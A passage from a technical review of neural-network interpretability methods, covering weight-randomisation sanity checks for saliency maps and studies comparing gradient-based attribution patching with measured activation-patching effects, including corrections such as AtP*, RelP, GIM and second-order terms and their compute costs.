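A likely reason is that ImageNet photographs usually contain one main object. A map that outlines this object will highlight patches that matter to the label, even if the map doesn't depend on the layers that determine the label. Sixt and colleagues suggest that single-object datasets are why so few people had noticed the problem. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) reports a similar pattern. On VGG-16, guided backpropagation scored 0.632 for placing its attribution on the labelled object, against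 0.554 for integrated gradients and 0.425 for random scores. The guided backpropagation score is for whichever layer worked best for that method.

Binder and colleagues also explain why a correct map might change little when only the top layers are random:

- If the trained lower layers don't respond to a patch of sky, nothing built on top of them can respond to it either. The sky should score near zero before and after.
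- Some networks have skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, randomising one layer often left the scores for the 1,000 labels strongly correlated with the original ones. If the output hardly changes, its explanation shouldn't change much.
- Large activations tend to dominate whatever random weights come next. Suppose a neuron receives equally many large and small activations, and the large ones are ten times as big. When the large ones add up to a positive contribution, the small ones outweigh it only about 3% of the time.

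They conclude that the test should be used only to check whether randomisation affects the map, not to rank the methods that pass. They don't dispute that maps should depend on the weights.

### Repaired tests and recent practice

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two fixes for the randomisation test. The first reduces the advantage of noisy methods. It averages the maps from 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. It also randomises from the bottom up, so that no trained early features remain. Averaging made gradient-based methods look worse, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, and barely affected guided backpropagation. The gap between the best and worst methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on VGG-16. One drawback is that the test now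 evaluates an averaged map instead of the one a user would see.

The second repair avoids comparing maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's scores into bins and computes the entropy ξ, which is high when the scores spread evenly over many bins. A method's result is the relative rise after randomising the whole network:

(ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before.

The idea is that a random network has nothing orderly to explain, so its map should be more disordered. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranks above the plain gradient, which reverses the original finding. But the entropy of the scores doesn't depend on where they are in the image. If the same scores highlighted the left half before randomisation and the right half after, the map would have changed completely, but the result would still be 0. Random scores should rank last, but they didn't always.

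Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliable each test is by checking whether its results stay stable under slight disturbances and change under severe ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 across 16 settings, and the repaired tests scored between 0.53 and 0.74. Each repaired test scored higher than the original in 12 of the 16 settings. No attribution method was consistently best. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so all of them, including guided backpropagation, passed on the yes-or-no question of whether the maps change.

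Researchers still use the test, and its result can depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which studies a classifier for medical images, one type of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full randomisation. Yet only 10.9% of the patches in its top-scoring tenth stayed there, close to the 10% expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank the three pixels in opposite orders.

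Some recent tests address only part of the criticism. *Playing the network backward* (2026) drops SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, and reports rank correlation without signs and a measure of edge directions. Noise also scores close to zero on both, and dropping the signs discards the information that distinguished integrated gradients from a picture of the input. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten randomly chosen layers and also checks that shuffling the image's pixels changes the map, which an edge detector would easily pass.

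*GNN-VIEW* (2026) has a more useful control. It applies the parameter test to a weather-forecasting network, using five sets of random weights, and also measures how closely each map resembles the input, which can reveal a map that mostly reproduces the input. Integrated gradients and gradient × input both did well on the parameter test, for forecasts of Hurricane Laura and for randomly chosen targets.

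### What follows from failing or passing

The parameter test is itself an intervention in which the weights are the cause and the map is the effect. As with other causal claims, one clear change in the map is enough to prove that it depends on the weights, provided the change isn't just random noise from the method, but unchanged maps alone can't prove that it doesn't. There is a strong case that guided backpropagation and related methods are insensitive to later layers, because the theorems explain the experimental results. The similarity scores alone would be weaker evidence.

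A method that ignores some of the weights cannot support causal claims that depend on them. Suppose two networks share their early layers, and a patch of fur raises the score for "dog" in one and lowers it in the other. A method that ignores the later layers gives both networks the same map, so the map can't be evidence of the patch's effect in either one. The map might still be right about one network by luck, and a deletion test could confirm that, but the evidence would then come from the deletion test.

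Passing the parameter and data tests shows that a method's scores depend on the model's weights and training labels, but not that the scores are correct. For example, a method applied to M = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ might mistakenly give x₁ the score w₂ and x₂ the score w₁. Its scores change whenever the weights do, so it passes the parameter test, and it passes the data test if training on different labels leads to different weights. If w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1, the method gives x₂ three times the score of x₁, although x₁ has three times the effect per unit.

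Sarpong and Commey therefore call the checks necessary but not sufficient. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the parameter test as a measure of fidelity, which makes it sound stronger than it is. The plain gradient passes this test even though it misses saturated features. Neither check can detect that error, because neither changes a feature and compares the effect with the feature's score.

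## How well do gradients predict activation patching?

Several studies have compared gradient estimates with the measured effects of patching the same parts of a network. Agreement ranges from almost perfect to none.

### Nanda's first comparison

Attribution patching assumes that M is close to linear in each component's value, at least between the two values being compared. In 2023, Nanda argued that this is plausible when the two prompts differ in only one detail, because patching a component then changes little. Nanda tested the idea on GPT-2 small with the two-name task.

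The estimates matched the measured effects well for attention heads (including their queries, keys, values and attention weights) and for most layer outputs. They were poor for the first MLP layer and for the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

Nanda attributes the residual stream result to LayerNorm, which rescales the running total to a standard size before each layer uses it. Suppose the total consists of two numbers, v₁ and v₂, and M is the first number after rescaling, v₁/√(v₁² + v₂²). The table shows what happens when a patch changes v₁ from 1 to −1.

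| Value of v₂ | Gradient times change | Effect Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.71 | −1.41 |
| 10 | −0.197 | −0.199 |

When v₁ is a small part of the total, rescaling is nearly linear and the estimate is 1% off, but the estimate falls to half the true effect when v₁ is a large part. The estimate should be least accurate for patching the whole residual stream, because that replaces everything in it.

The mathematical argument that LayerNorm's rescaling causes errors in attribution patching is correct, but the rescaling doesn't seem to be the main source of error in GPT-2. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 small fine-tuned to work without the rescaling. On the residual stream, attribution patching was no more accurate for this version than for the original model or for a control fine-tuned in the same way but with LayerNorm kept, so other nonlinear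 steps must cause much of the error.

Nanda suggests that GPT-2 uses its first MLP layer as an extension of the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. There are only about 50,000 tokens, so the model only needs to behave sensibly at that many separate points. The slope at one point may reveal little about the output at another.

Nanda also noticed false positives among the backup heads. Their nonlinear responses can cancel over the full change from one prompt to the other but not over a small part of it, so the gradient gives a high score to a head whose measured effect is close to zero. Nanda wasn't very concerned about this, because someone who patches the highest-scoring components will discover a false positive, but will never check a component that the gradient wrongly scored near zero.

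### Connections between components

A head's output goes to many later components. A researcher can patch a single connection by replacing that output only in the input to one of those components. Nanda expected the linear estimate to be even more reasonable here than when the output is replaced everywhere, since the change is smaller.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored every connection this way and kept the ones with the largest scores. They compared the resulting circuits with those earlier researchers had found for three tasks: the two-name task, completing the documentation of a Python function, and predicting a later date. Averaged over the tasks, the gradient scores recovered the known circuits better than ACDC, an automated method that removes connections after actually patching them, although one version of ACDC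 did better on one task. In the two-name task, only six connections outside the known circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25.

The estimates were not accurate, however. On the Python task, which uses a small four-layer model, Syed and colleagues also measured the effect of patching the connections. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27).

The paper wrongly infers from the best-fit line's slope of 0.531 that attribution patching makes connections look about twice as important as they are. The slope of an ordinary best-fit line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two variables' spreads. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 implies that the estimates and the effects were spread out about equally. The estimates were unreliable rather than uniformly doubled, and halving them all would leave most of the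 error.

Some of the worst overestimates were for connections that start at the embeddings. When Syed and colleagues gradually changed one of these connections from its original value to its replacement, M changed quickly at first and then more slowly, so the initial slope exaggerated the total change. They suggest that mixtures of two embeddings are strange inputs for the model, which fits Nanda's remark that tokens are separate points.

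Such poor estimates can still recover the circuits well because recovery only requires the connections in the circuit to score higher than the rest. The reference circuits are also imperfect, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge, so a method can match them without measuring effects correctly. Syed and colleagues got better results by using gradients to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest.

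They also point out that the estimate fails completely for one output score, KL divergence, which ACDC's designers recommended for measuring how far the patched model's predictions have moved from the original ones. KL divergence is 0 before any patch and can't be negative, so it starts at its minimum. Its slope there is 0 for every connection, so every estimate is 0 too.

### Learned features

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) compared gradient estimates with activation patching for learned features in Pythia-70M. It used 30 sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete", not "managers". The estimates were generally good, but too low for the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, which is roughly where Nanda's had failed.

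Averaging the gradient over ten points between the original value and the replacement made these estimates considerably better, so much of the error came from the gradient changing between the two values. Components that feed into one another need separate runs, so the number of runs grows with the depth of the network. This was practical for Marks and colleagues because their models were small. Features in the same layer can share runs, but they must then all be changed together, so interactions between them can still cause errors.

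### Every connection in a model of fly vision

Most comparisons cover one task or a sample of components. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured the effect of every connection in flyvis, a network whose wiring follows a map of the fruit fly's visual system. Other researchers had trained it to estimate motion in videos. All the connections from one of its 64 cell types to another share a single adjustable strength, which gives 604 classes of connection, few enough to intervene on each one.

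Dhawan did this in ten trained versions of the network, for two output scores. One was the motion the network reported for a moving striped pattern. The other was the reversed motion it reported when the stripes also swapped light and dark. Each intervention replaced a connection's current with one of three things:

- zero
- its average current on other videos
- its frame-by-frame current from the other pattern.

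The average has to come from other videos because an average over the test video would carry information about that video.

Gradient times change needs a different δ for each replacement. Dhawan calculated scores with the right δ for each, and also tested how well the scores for zeroing predicted the effects of the other two replacements. The last two columns show how well each score picks out the 20 connections with the largest measured effects. AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random connection from those 20 above a random connection from the rest, so guessing gives 0.5.

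| Score built for | Intervention measured | Rank correlation, all 604 | AUROC | Share of the true top 20 in the score's top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.893 | 0.927 | 50% |
| Average | Average | 0.872 | 0.970 | 66% |
| Zero | Average | 0.126 | 0.933 | 49% |
| Other pattern | Other pattern | 0.788 | 0.961 | 57% |
| Zero | Other pattern | 0.123 | 0.943 | 48% |

A single gradient predicts the order of the effects well if δ is chosen correctly. Otherwise it barely predicts the order, though it still separates the most important connections from the rest. The derivatives did not cause the poor predictions, because the scores for averages and for zeroing use the same backward pass.

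Integrated gradients did worse than the single-gradient estimate, even when Dhawan matched its baseline to the intervention. For replacement by averages, its rank correlations on the two output scores were 0.565 and 0.385, against 0.884 and 0.860 for the single gradient. Integrated gradients changes all 604 connections together along its path, while each measured intervention changes only one. In this network, changing all the connections at once evidently caused larger errors than ignoring curvature did.

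### Why a good shortlist can have the wrong effect sizes

Suppose a connection carries a current of 5 in the test video and averages 6 in other videos, and M rises by 2 per unit of current. Setting the current to zero lowers M by 10, but replacing it with the average raises M by 2. A score built for zeroing gets the size and direction of the second effect wrong. But if M hardly responds to a connection's current, neither intervention changes M much. The scores for the two interventions use the same slope, so they tend to agree about which connections could matter.

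The two measures of success also differ in what they measure. AUROC depends only on how well a score separates the top 20 connections from the other 584, whereas rank correlation counts all 604 equally. A score that put the true top 20 first and ordered the rest at random would have an AUROC of 1, but its rank correlation would average only about 0.10. An AUROC of 0.933 is therefore compatible with a rank correlation of 0.126.

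The correlation was low even among the connections with the 100 largest effects. For these, Dhawan found that the scores built for zeroing had a correlation of just 0.132 with the effects of replacement by averages, compared with 0.783 for the scores built for replacement by averages. Measurement noise doesn't explain the low correlation, since repeated measurements of the effects had rank correlations of at least 0.98 with each other.

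An AUROC of 0.933 is also less impressive than it sounds, because a connection in the true top 20 still has, on average, about 39 connections from outside the group ranked above it. Even at 0.970, the highest AUROC in the table, the average is about 18.

*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared gradient estimates with the measured effects of replacing the activations of single attention heads in Llama-3.1-70B with average values. The two agreed strongly on the sizes of the effects and on which heads had the largest ones, but less well on the ranking of all the heads. This can happen when a few heads have large effects and the rest have effects close to zero, because the large effects dominate a correlation of sizes, while tiny errors are enough to reorder the other heads. The same estimates can therefore look excellent or mediocre, depending on which measure a study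 reports.

### Two models that control robots

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two models that produce a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. In both, they patched the output of the attention block in individual layers of the part that generates movements.

The contrast inputs came from changing the instruction. Some changes replaced words with synonyms or more general terms, some reversed a direction, such as "left" to "right", some named an object that wasn't there, and some deleted the instruction. The output score M was the squared error between the model's predicted movement and the movement in a recorded demonstration. Each patch started from the run with the altered instruction and restored one layer's value from the run with the correct instruction. A negative effect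 therefore means that restoring the layer improved the prediction.

| Model | Correlation of sizes | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5 without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

The gradient estimates were excellent for GR00T but almost useless for π0.5. The most serious errors in π0.5 were estimates with the wrong sign. For layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the estimates were slightly positive, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but the measured effects were between about −0.05 and −0.35. Restoring these layers improved the prediction considerably, whereas the estimates implied almost no effect or slight harm.

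Wulff and Cangelosi suspect a threshold or saturation inside the network. The squared error in M could also make the estimate inaccurate, but it can't explain the reversed sign. If the network's movements responded linearly to the patched value, M would curve upwards, as a² does, and the true effect would be more positive than the estimate. The true effect was more negative, so the movements must have responded nonlinearly.

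The sign reversal is also only part of the problem. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation somewhat but hardly changed the correlation of sizes. In the remaining cases, the estimates followed the measured effects reasonably well in early layers but were increasingly too small in later ones.

The study doesn't establish why the models differ. GR00T brings in the instruction through dedicated attention layers, while π0.5 processes it in attention layers shared with the rest of the model, but the two differ in many other ways. The comparison may also miss some errors. Wulff and Cangelosi used the gradient estimates to decide which layers to patch, so a layer whose estimate was wrongly close to zero was less likely to be patched.

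### Forecasting models

Agreement was much closer in a study of forecasting. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained transformers to predict the next values in simulated time series. They scored each past value with a modified form of gradient × input and averaged the size of the score over many samples. They then changed each input by one standard deviation and measured the average effect on the predictions. The scores and effects were "highly correlated", and the correlation was stronger when the simulated process was linear.

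The linear case is an easy test because the average score has to be proportional to the effect of changing the input. Every variable was standardised, so if the data follow a bell curve, values are on average about 0.8 standard deviations from the mean. For an input with weight w, the average score is then about 0.8 × |w|, and the effect of a one-standard-deviation change is |w|. The nonlinear case is better evidence, but averaging over samples can hide large errors on individual ones, and the changes were to inputs, not internal components.

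The paper's main and more ambitious claim is that these scores can identify which variables influence which in the process that generated the data. The theory averages the squared gradient over the data, which avoids relying on a zero derivative at a single point. If the average is zero, the slope is zero practically everywhere in the data, and the prediction doesn't depend on that input.

Conclusions about the outside process require further assumptions, including that hidden variables don't create misleading links between the observed ones. The transformers learned more false links when the simulations included more hidden variables. A gradient can then describe the forecaster correctly but misrepresent the outside process.

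### Which estimates to trust, and for what

The type of component is some guide to how good the estimate will be.

| What the researcher changes | Agreement with the measured effect |
|---|---|
| Outputs of attention heads | Good in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-70B |
| Queries and keys | Good in GPT-2 small, but with serious misses in Pythia-12B |
| First MLP layer and early residual stream | Poor in GPT-2 small, and too low in Pythia-70M |
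| Connections from the embeddings | Some far too high in the four-layer Python model |
| Attention outputs in robot-control models | Almost perfect in GR00T, absent in π0.5 |

In the robot models, patching the same kind of component with the same kinds of instruction gave opposite results, so component type alone is not a reliable guide. Someone working with a new model needs to measure at least some effects in that model, and should include components with low estimates as well as high ones.

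The size of the change also matters, but only relative to what it is later combined with, as in the rescaling example. Patching a single connection can still make a large change in this sense. For example, if the connection starts at the embeddings, patching it can replace one token's embedding with another's.

For shortlisting, moderate errors are acceptable if the list is long enough. The fly model was tested on 20 combinations of network and output score, each with its own 20 most important connections, for a total of 400. Even the attribution scores built for replacement by averages ranked 72 of these 400 outside their top 40. A researcher who patched the top 40 connections for each combination, twice as many as the number sought, would therefore miss 18% of the most important ones. That is acceptable for a first search, but a connection's absence from the list doesn't show that it is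 unimportant.

To state the size or direction of an effect, a researcher should patch the component, because a gradient estimate can have the wrong sign. The errors in these estimates may be concentrated in a few places. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports that four components in GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error, and that the errors tended to go in a consistent direction.

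Finding a set of connections that can produce the behaviour on its own is harder still. Dhawan set all but the highest-ranked connections in the fly model to zero and checked whether the network still reported motion correctly in at least six of eight videos. The network needed a median of 320 connections when they were ranked by their true individual effects, and all 604 when they were ranked by the gradient estimate. Errors in the estimate explain part of that failure, but even perfect measurements of single connections don't show which ones work together.

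## Can the errors be detected and corrected cheaply?

Patching one component on one prompt takes a single forward pass and gives that component's exact effect. A method for fixing errors in gradient estimates is therefore worthwhile only if it takes less compute than one forward pass for each estimate it improves. It can do this by improving many estimates at once or by picking out the few that need checking.

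### Fixing saturation and cancellation

AtP*, the method of Kramár and colleagues, adds two corrections to attribution patching, one for saturated attention and one for cancelling routes.

The first correction recalculates the attention weights exactly when a patch changes a query or key, and uses the gradient only for the steps after them. For a query, AtP* combines the query from the contrast input with the keys from the original input and applies the softmax. It then multiplies the change in each attention weight by the derivative of M with respect to that weight. In the earlier example, where a patch lowered an attention weight by 0.88 but the gradient estimate was a fall of 0.003, AtP* uses 0.88. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

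The second correction, GradDrop, sets the gradient through one layer to zero, recomputes every estimate, and repeats this for each layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by one less than the number of layers. In the earlier example of cancellation, a component's estimate combined 10 from its direct route with −9.99 from later layers, giving 0.01 instead of 1. If the −9.99 comes through a single layer, dropping that layer gives an estimate of 10. The GradDrop score is then about 0.30 in a network with 36 layers and 0.92 in one with 12.

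Either score could put the component on a shortlist, but neither estimates its effect, because the score has no sign and depends on the number of layers. A component whose routes really do cancel would also score highly, but patching it would reveal the false positive. GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results. It helps less when a researcher averages over many prompts, because averaging already reduces the problem.

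Zhang and Wang tested their own version of AtP* on Pythia-410M. The typical error fell from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads, but only from 35.2% to 33.8% for neurons. They describe the softmax step as a linear approximation, whereas Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly, so these figures may not apply to the original method.

### Bounding what the shortlist missed

Kramár and colleagues also offer a check on the components that AtP* ranked too low to patch. The researcher patches random groups of these components and, for each component, compares the average effect of the groups that include it with that of the groups that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component left off the shortlist. The same random groups provide evidence about every component, so the check can take far less computation than patching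 each one.

The check assumes that effects roughly add up. In M = min(1, x₁ + x₂), the two features are redundant when both are 1. If each random group includes each feature with probability 0.1, then on average a tenth of the groups that include x₁ also include x₂, and removing both lowers M by 1. Groups with x₁ therefore lower M by 0.1 on average, and groups without x₁ have no effect. The check assigns x₁ an effect of −0.1, although removing x₁ alone does nothing. This is an error if the question is about single effects, but it is also a sign of redundancy that neither gradients nor single patches provide.

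### Changing the rules of the backward pass

RelP (relevance patching) and GIM keep the cost of attribution patching but replace some of the derivatives in the backward pass. Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced RelP in 2025, adapting the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation. *Matryoshka attribution* lists the main changes:

- When a layer rescales its input to a standard size, RelP treats the scaling factor as a constant.
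- Some activation functions multiply a neuron's input by a factor that depends on that input. RelP treats the factor as a constant.
- RelP treats attention weights as constants, so queries and keys get no score through them.

The rescaling example from the comparison with patching shows what this can do. There, M = v₁/√(v₁² + v₂²), with both numbers at 1.

| Change to v₁ | Ordinary gradient times change | With the scale held constant | Effect Δ |
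|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 to −1 | −0.71 | −1.41 | −1.41 |
| from 1 to 3 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.24 |

The RelP rule is exact for the first change, because the scale is the same before and after it. For the second, it doubles an estimate that was already too high. Replacing derivatives this way relies on a guess about which kinds of change are common in practice. RelP also barely improves the estimate for a neuron that is switched off on the original input, because the constant factor it uses is then close to 0.

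GIM, by Joakim Edin and colleagues, targets saturated attention. In the backward pass, it computes the slope of the softmax as if the attention scores were half as large. For a token whose score leads by 8, this raises the slope from 0.0003 to 0.009. If a patch changes that lead to −2, GIM predicts that the attention weight will fall by 0.09, compared with 0.003 using the ordinary slope. The true fall is 0.88. When the lead is 0, the ordinary slope is accurate for small changes, but GIM halves it.

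The evidence on GIM is mixed, even within one paper. In the same small test as AtP*, Zhang and Wang found that GIM lowered the typical error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. In their main comparison, which covers only the five heads with the largest effects, GIM did significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On GPT-2 small's two-name task, it raised the error from 18% to 55%. GIM may improve the estimates for typical heads while distorting those for the most important ones. Its inventors designed it to find good sets of connections, which is a different goal from accurately estimating each head's effect.

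### Averaging along a path

Averaging the gradient along a path for one component at a time gives exact effects if there are enough points, but it takes much more compute than patching. Ten points take ten forward and ten backward passes per component, while patching takes one forward pass. For the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and Wang estimate that ten points would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one GPU for a whole task.

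EAP-IG, which Michael Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this extra computation by moving the whole network along the path at once, so it needs only a handful of passes however many connections it scores. As with integrated gradients, each score therefore mixes a connection's own effect with its interactions.

A version for whole components adds a second approximation. It multiplies the average gradient by the component's total change, as if the component changed at a steady rate as the input does. Suppose c = x² and M = c², and x goes from 0 to 1. The slope of M with respect to c is 2c = 2x², which averages ⅔ over evenly spaced values of x. Since c changes by 1 in total, its score is ⅔, although it is responsible for M's whole rise of 1. Multiplying each slope by the change in c over that step, as Dhamdhere's method does, gives the correct score of 1. *Matryoshka attribution*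 reports that the two methods agree strongly in practice, so this error seems to be minor in language models.

EAP-IG's results can also vary when the prompts or the method's settings change, as Méloux, Peyrard and Portet document in a 2026 variance analysis cited by Zhang and Wang. A connection that appears in one circuit may therefore reflect the sample of prompts. To check this, one can rerun the method on other samples, which takes little compute because each run needs so few passes.

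### A score for unreliable estimates

Zhang and Wang propose a way to detect bad estimates before patching anything. The reliability score compares the second-order term of the effect, which attribution patching ignores, with the first-order estimate:

score = |δᵀHδ| / (2|g·δ|).

Here g is the gradient, H is the matrix of second derivatives and δ is the change. A score near 0 suggests the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means the neglected term is as large as the estimate. The table shows the score for M = a² at a = 1, where g and H are both 2.

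| Change δ | Estimate | Effect Δ | Score | Error as a share of the estimate | Error as a share of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| −1 | −2 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −3 | −6 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

In this case, the score is exactly the error as a share of the estimate, because a² has no terms above second order. It doesn't give the error as a share of the true effect, which is unknown without patching. Here, an estimate can have the wrong sign only if its score is above 1, as in the last row.

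Saturation can make the score undefined. For M = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, both derivatives are 0, so the score is 0/0. Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite whenever the estimate is 0. That rule flags the saturated feature, but also every feature that the network ignores.

In a test on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the score detected bad estimates (those off by more than 50%) with an AUROC of 0.70, where guessing gives 0.5. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the estimates and caught 89% of the bad ones, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. These figures imply that about 3% of the unflagged estimates were bad, compared with about 16% of all estimates. The score is therefore better at ruling out large errors than at identifying them.

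Zhang and Wang divided components into four groups by the size of the change, and separately by the size of the true effect. In every model they tested, the AUROC was above 0.97 in all groups except the one with the smallest values. Grouping by the size of the change is the useful method because a researcher can do it in advance, without the measurements of true effect that the score is meant to replace.

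### Adding the second-order term

The same calculation can correct an estimate. It needs only the product Hδ, which a second backward pass can provide, rather than the whole of H. The squared example, M = x₁²x₂ with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, shows the steps for setting x₁ to 0.

1. The first backward pass gives the derivative with respect to x₁, which is 2x₁x₂ = 12. Multiplying by the change of −3 gives an estimate of −36.
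2. As a formula, that estimate is −6x₁x₂. The second backward pass differentiates it with respect to x₁, which gives −6x₂ = −12.
3. Multiplying −12 by the change of −3 gives 36, and half of that is the correction, 18.
4. The corrected estimate is −36 + 18 = −18, which is the true effect.

The correction is exact here because M is quadratic in x₁. For the saturated function M = 1 − e^(−5x), the corrected estimate was only 0.12, when the actual fall was 0.993. The multi-step version splits the change into equal parts and recomputes both derivatives at the start of each. For the same function, it gives 0.87 with five steps and 0.96 with ten. Doubling the number of steps cuts the upper bound on the remaining error to a quarter and doubles the computation.

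Zhang and Wang compared these methods on fourteen combinations of model and task. The three tasks were the two-name task, completing a date range with a later year, and completing statements of fact. For the last two, they made the contrast input by replacing one token with a random one. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest measured effects, as a percentage of the range of effects across heads. The last column gives the error when the gradient is averaged over ten points for each head separately.

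| Model and task | Plain estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Path average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| GPT-2 small, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
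| Pythia-410M, years | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, years | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

One-step correction reduced the error in every case except Pythia-410M on the two-name task, where it raised the error from 22% to 47%. The changes there are so large that the second-order term overshoots. Five steps reduced the error to 18%. On the factual tasks, five steps removed only a small part of the error.

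The errors that remain after correction are weak evidence about the limits of gradients. Five-step correction and path averaging should both approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. On three of the factual tasks, the two methods reached almost the same error, which suggests that both had nearly converged, yet that error was between 32% and 64%. For Pythia-410M on the two-name task, using 35 points instead of 10 raised the path average's error from 17.3% to 18.5%. Unless M changes very abruptly along these paths, something other than curvature must be responsible, such as a mismatch between how the experimenters computed the estimates and how they measured the effects.

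The paper also reports that one-step correction cuts the top-five error for heads by 72% to 90%, but those percentages match its results for the median head, whose error in Pythia-410M fell from 4.1% to 1.1%. The improvement was usually much smaller for the heads with the largest effects.

The correction can still change which components a researcher notices. In GPT-2 small's two-name task, head L4H11 has the seventh-largest effect, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated it at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, although the error was 3.4 times the estimate. One-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The overall order of the heads barely changed. On GPT-2's date task, five-step correction increased recovery of the true top five heads from 70% to 83%.

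### Is the error in the component or after it?

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the curvature of everything downstream of the patched component, so methods based only on the component can't fix it. Their evidence comes from neurons patched before the activation function f, where the neuron's value is z. Across three model families, the second derivative of M with respect to z was 2 to 66 times as large as the second derivative of f, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the curvature of f alone produced errors of more than 750%, far larger than those of the uncorrected estimates.

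This comparison is unfair to the local correction. By the chain rule,

d²M/dz² = M′·f″(z) + M″·f′(z)²,

where M′ and M″ are the derivatives of M with respect to the neuron's output. The activation function's contribution is the first term, which includes M′. Zhang and Wang's local correction leaves M′ out. If M changes by 0.01 per unit of the neuron's output, their version is 100 times too large.

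Other results in the paper suggest the opposite for neurons. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for neurons patched before the activation function and 4% for neurons patched after it. The patch has the same effect in both cases, so the activation function must cause most of the larger error. Reading neurons after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues do, avoids that error without extra computation. For attention heads, however, Zhang and Wang patched the head's output, so all the curvature is downstream and correcting for it requires the rest of the network.

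### Is correcting cheaper than measuring?

Correcting the attribution for one component takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while measuring the component's effect exactly takes only one forward pass. The correction can therefore save computation only if the same product Hδ can be used for many components. Zhang and Wang say this is possible by changing all the components together and reading off each one's part of the result.

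That shortcut brings interactions between features back into the estimates. For M = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), gradient times change correctly gives −1 for setting either feature alone to 0. When both are set to 0 together, the second-order term is +1, and each feature's part of it is ½. The "corrected" estimates are therefore −½ each, which add up to the joint effect of −1 but are wrong for the single effects. Correcting the single effects requires a separate Hδ for each component.

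Zhang and colleagues, two of whom wrote the earlier paper, timed the separate version. The table shows their results for one task, completing factual statements, in layers of Gemma-2-9B with 14,336 neurons each. The reported error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.83% | 0.28 |
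| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.73% | 1.29 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.76% | 18.70 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.76% | 169.15 |
| Exact patching of every neuron | 0% | 53.43 |

Five-step correction of 256 neurons took three times as long as measuring all 14,336 exactly. In another test, computing one product Hδ took about as long as 15 exact measurements. Different software might narrow the gap, but on these figures a researcher would do better to patch a flagged component than to correct its attribution. The reliability score is also slow to compute because it needs the same product.

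### Learning from a few exact measurements

An exact measurement also shows the error in the gradient estimate, and other estimates may have similar errors. Zhang and colleagues' method, Guided-AP, uses this in two settings.

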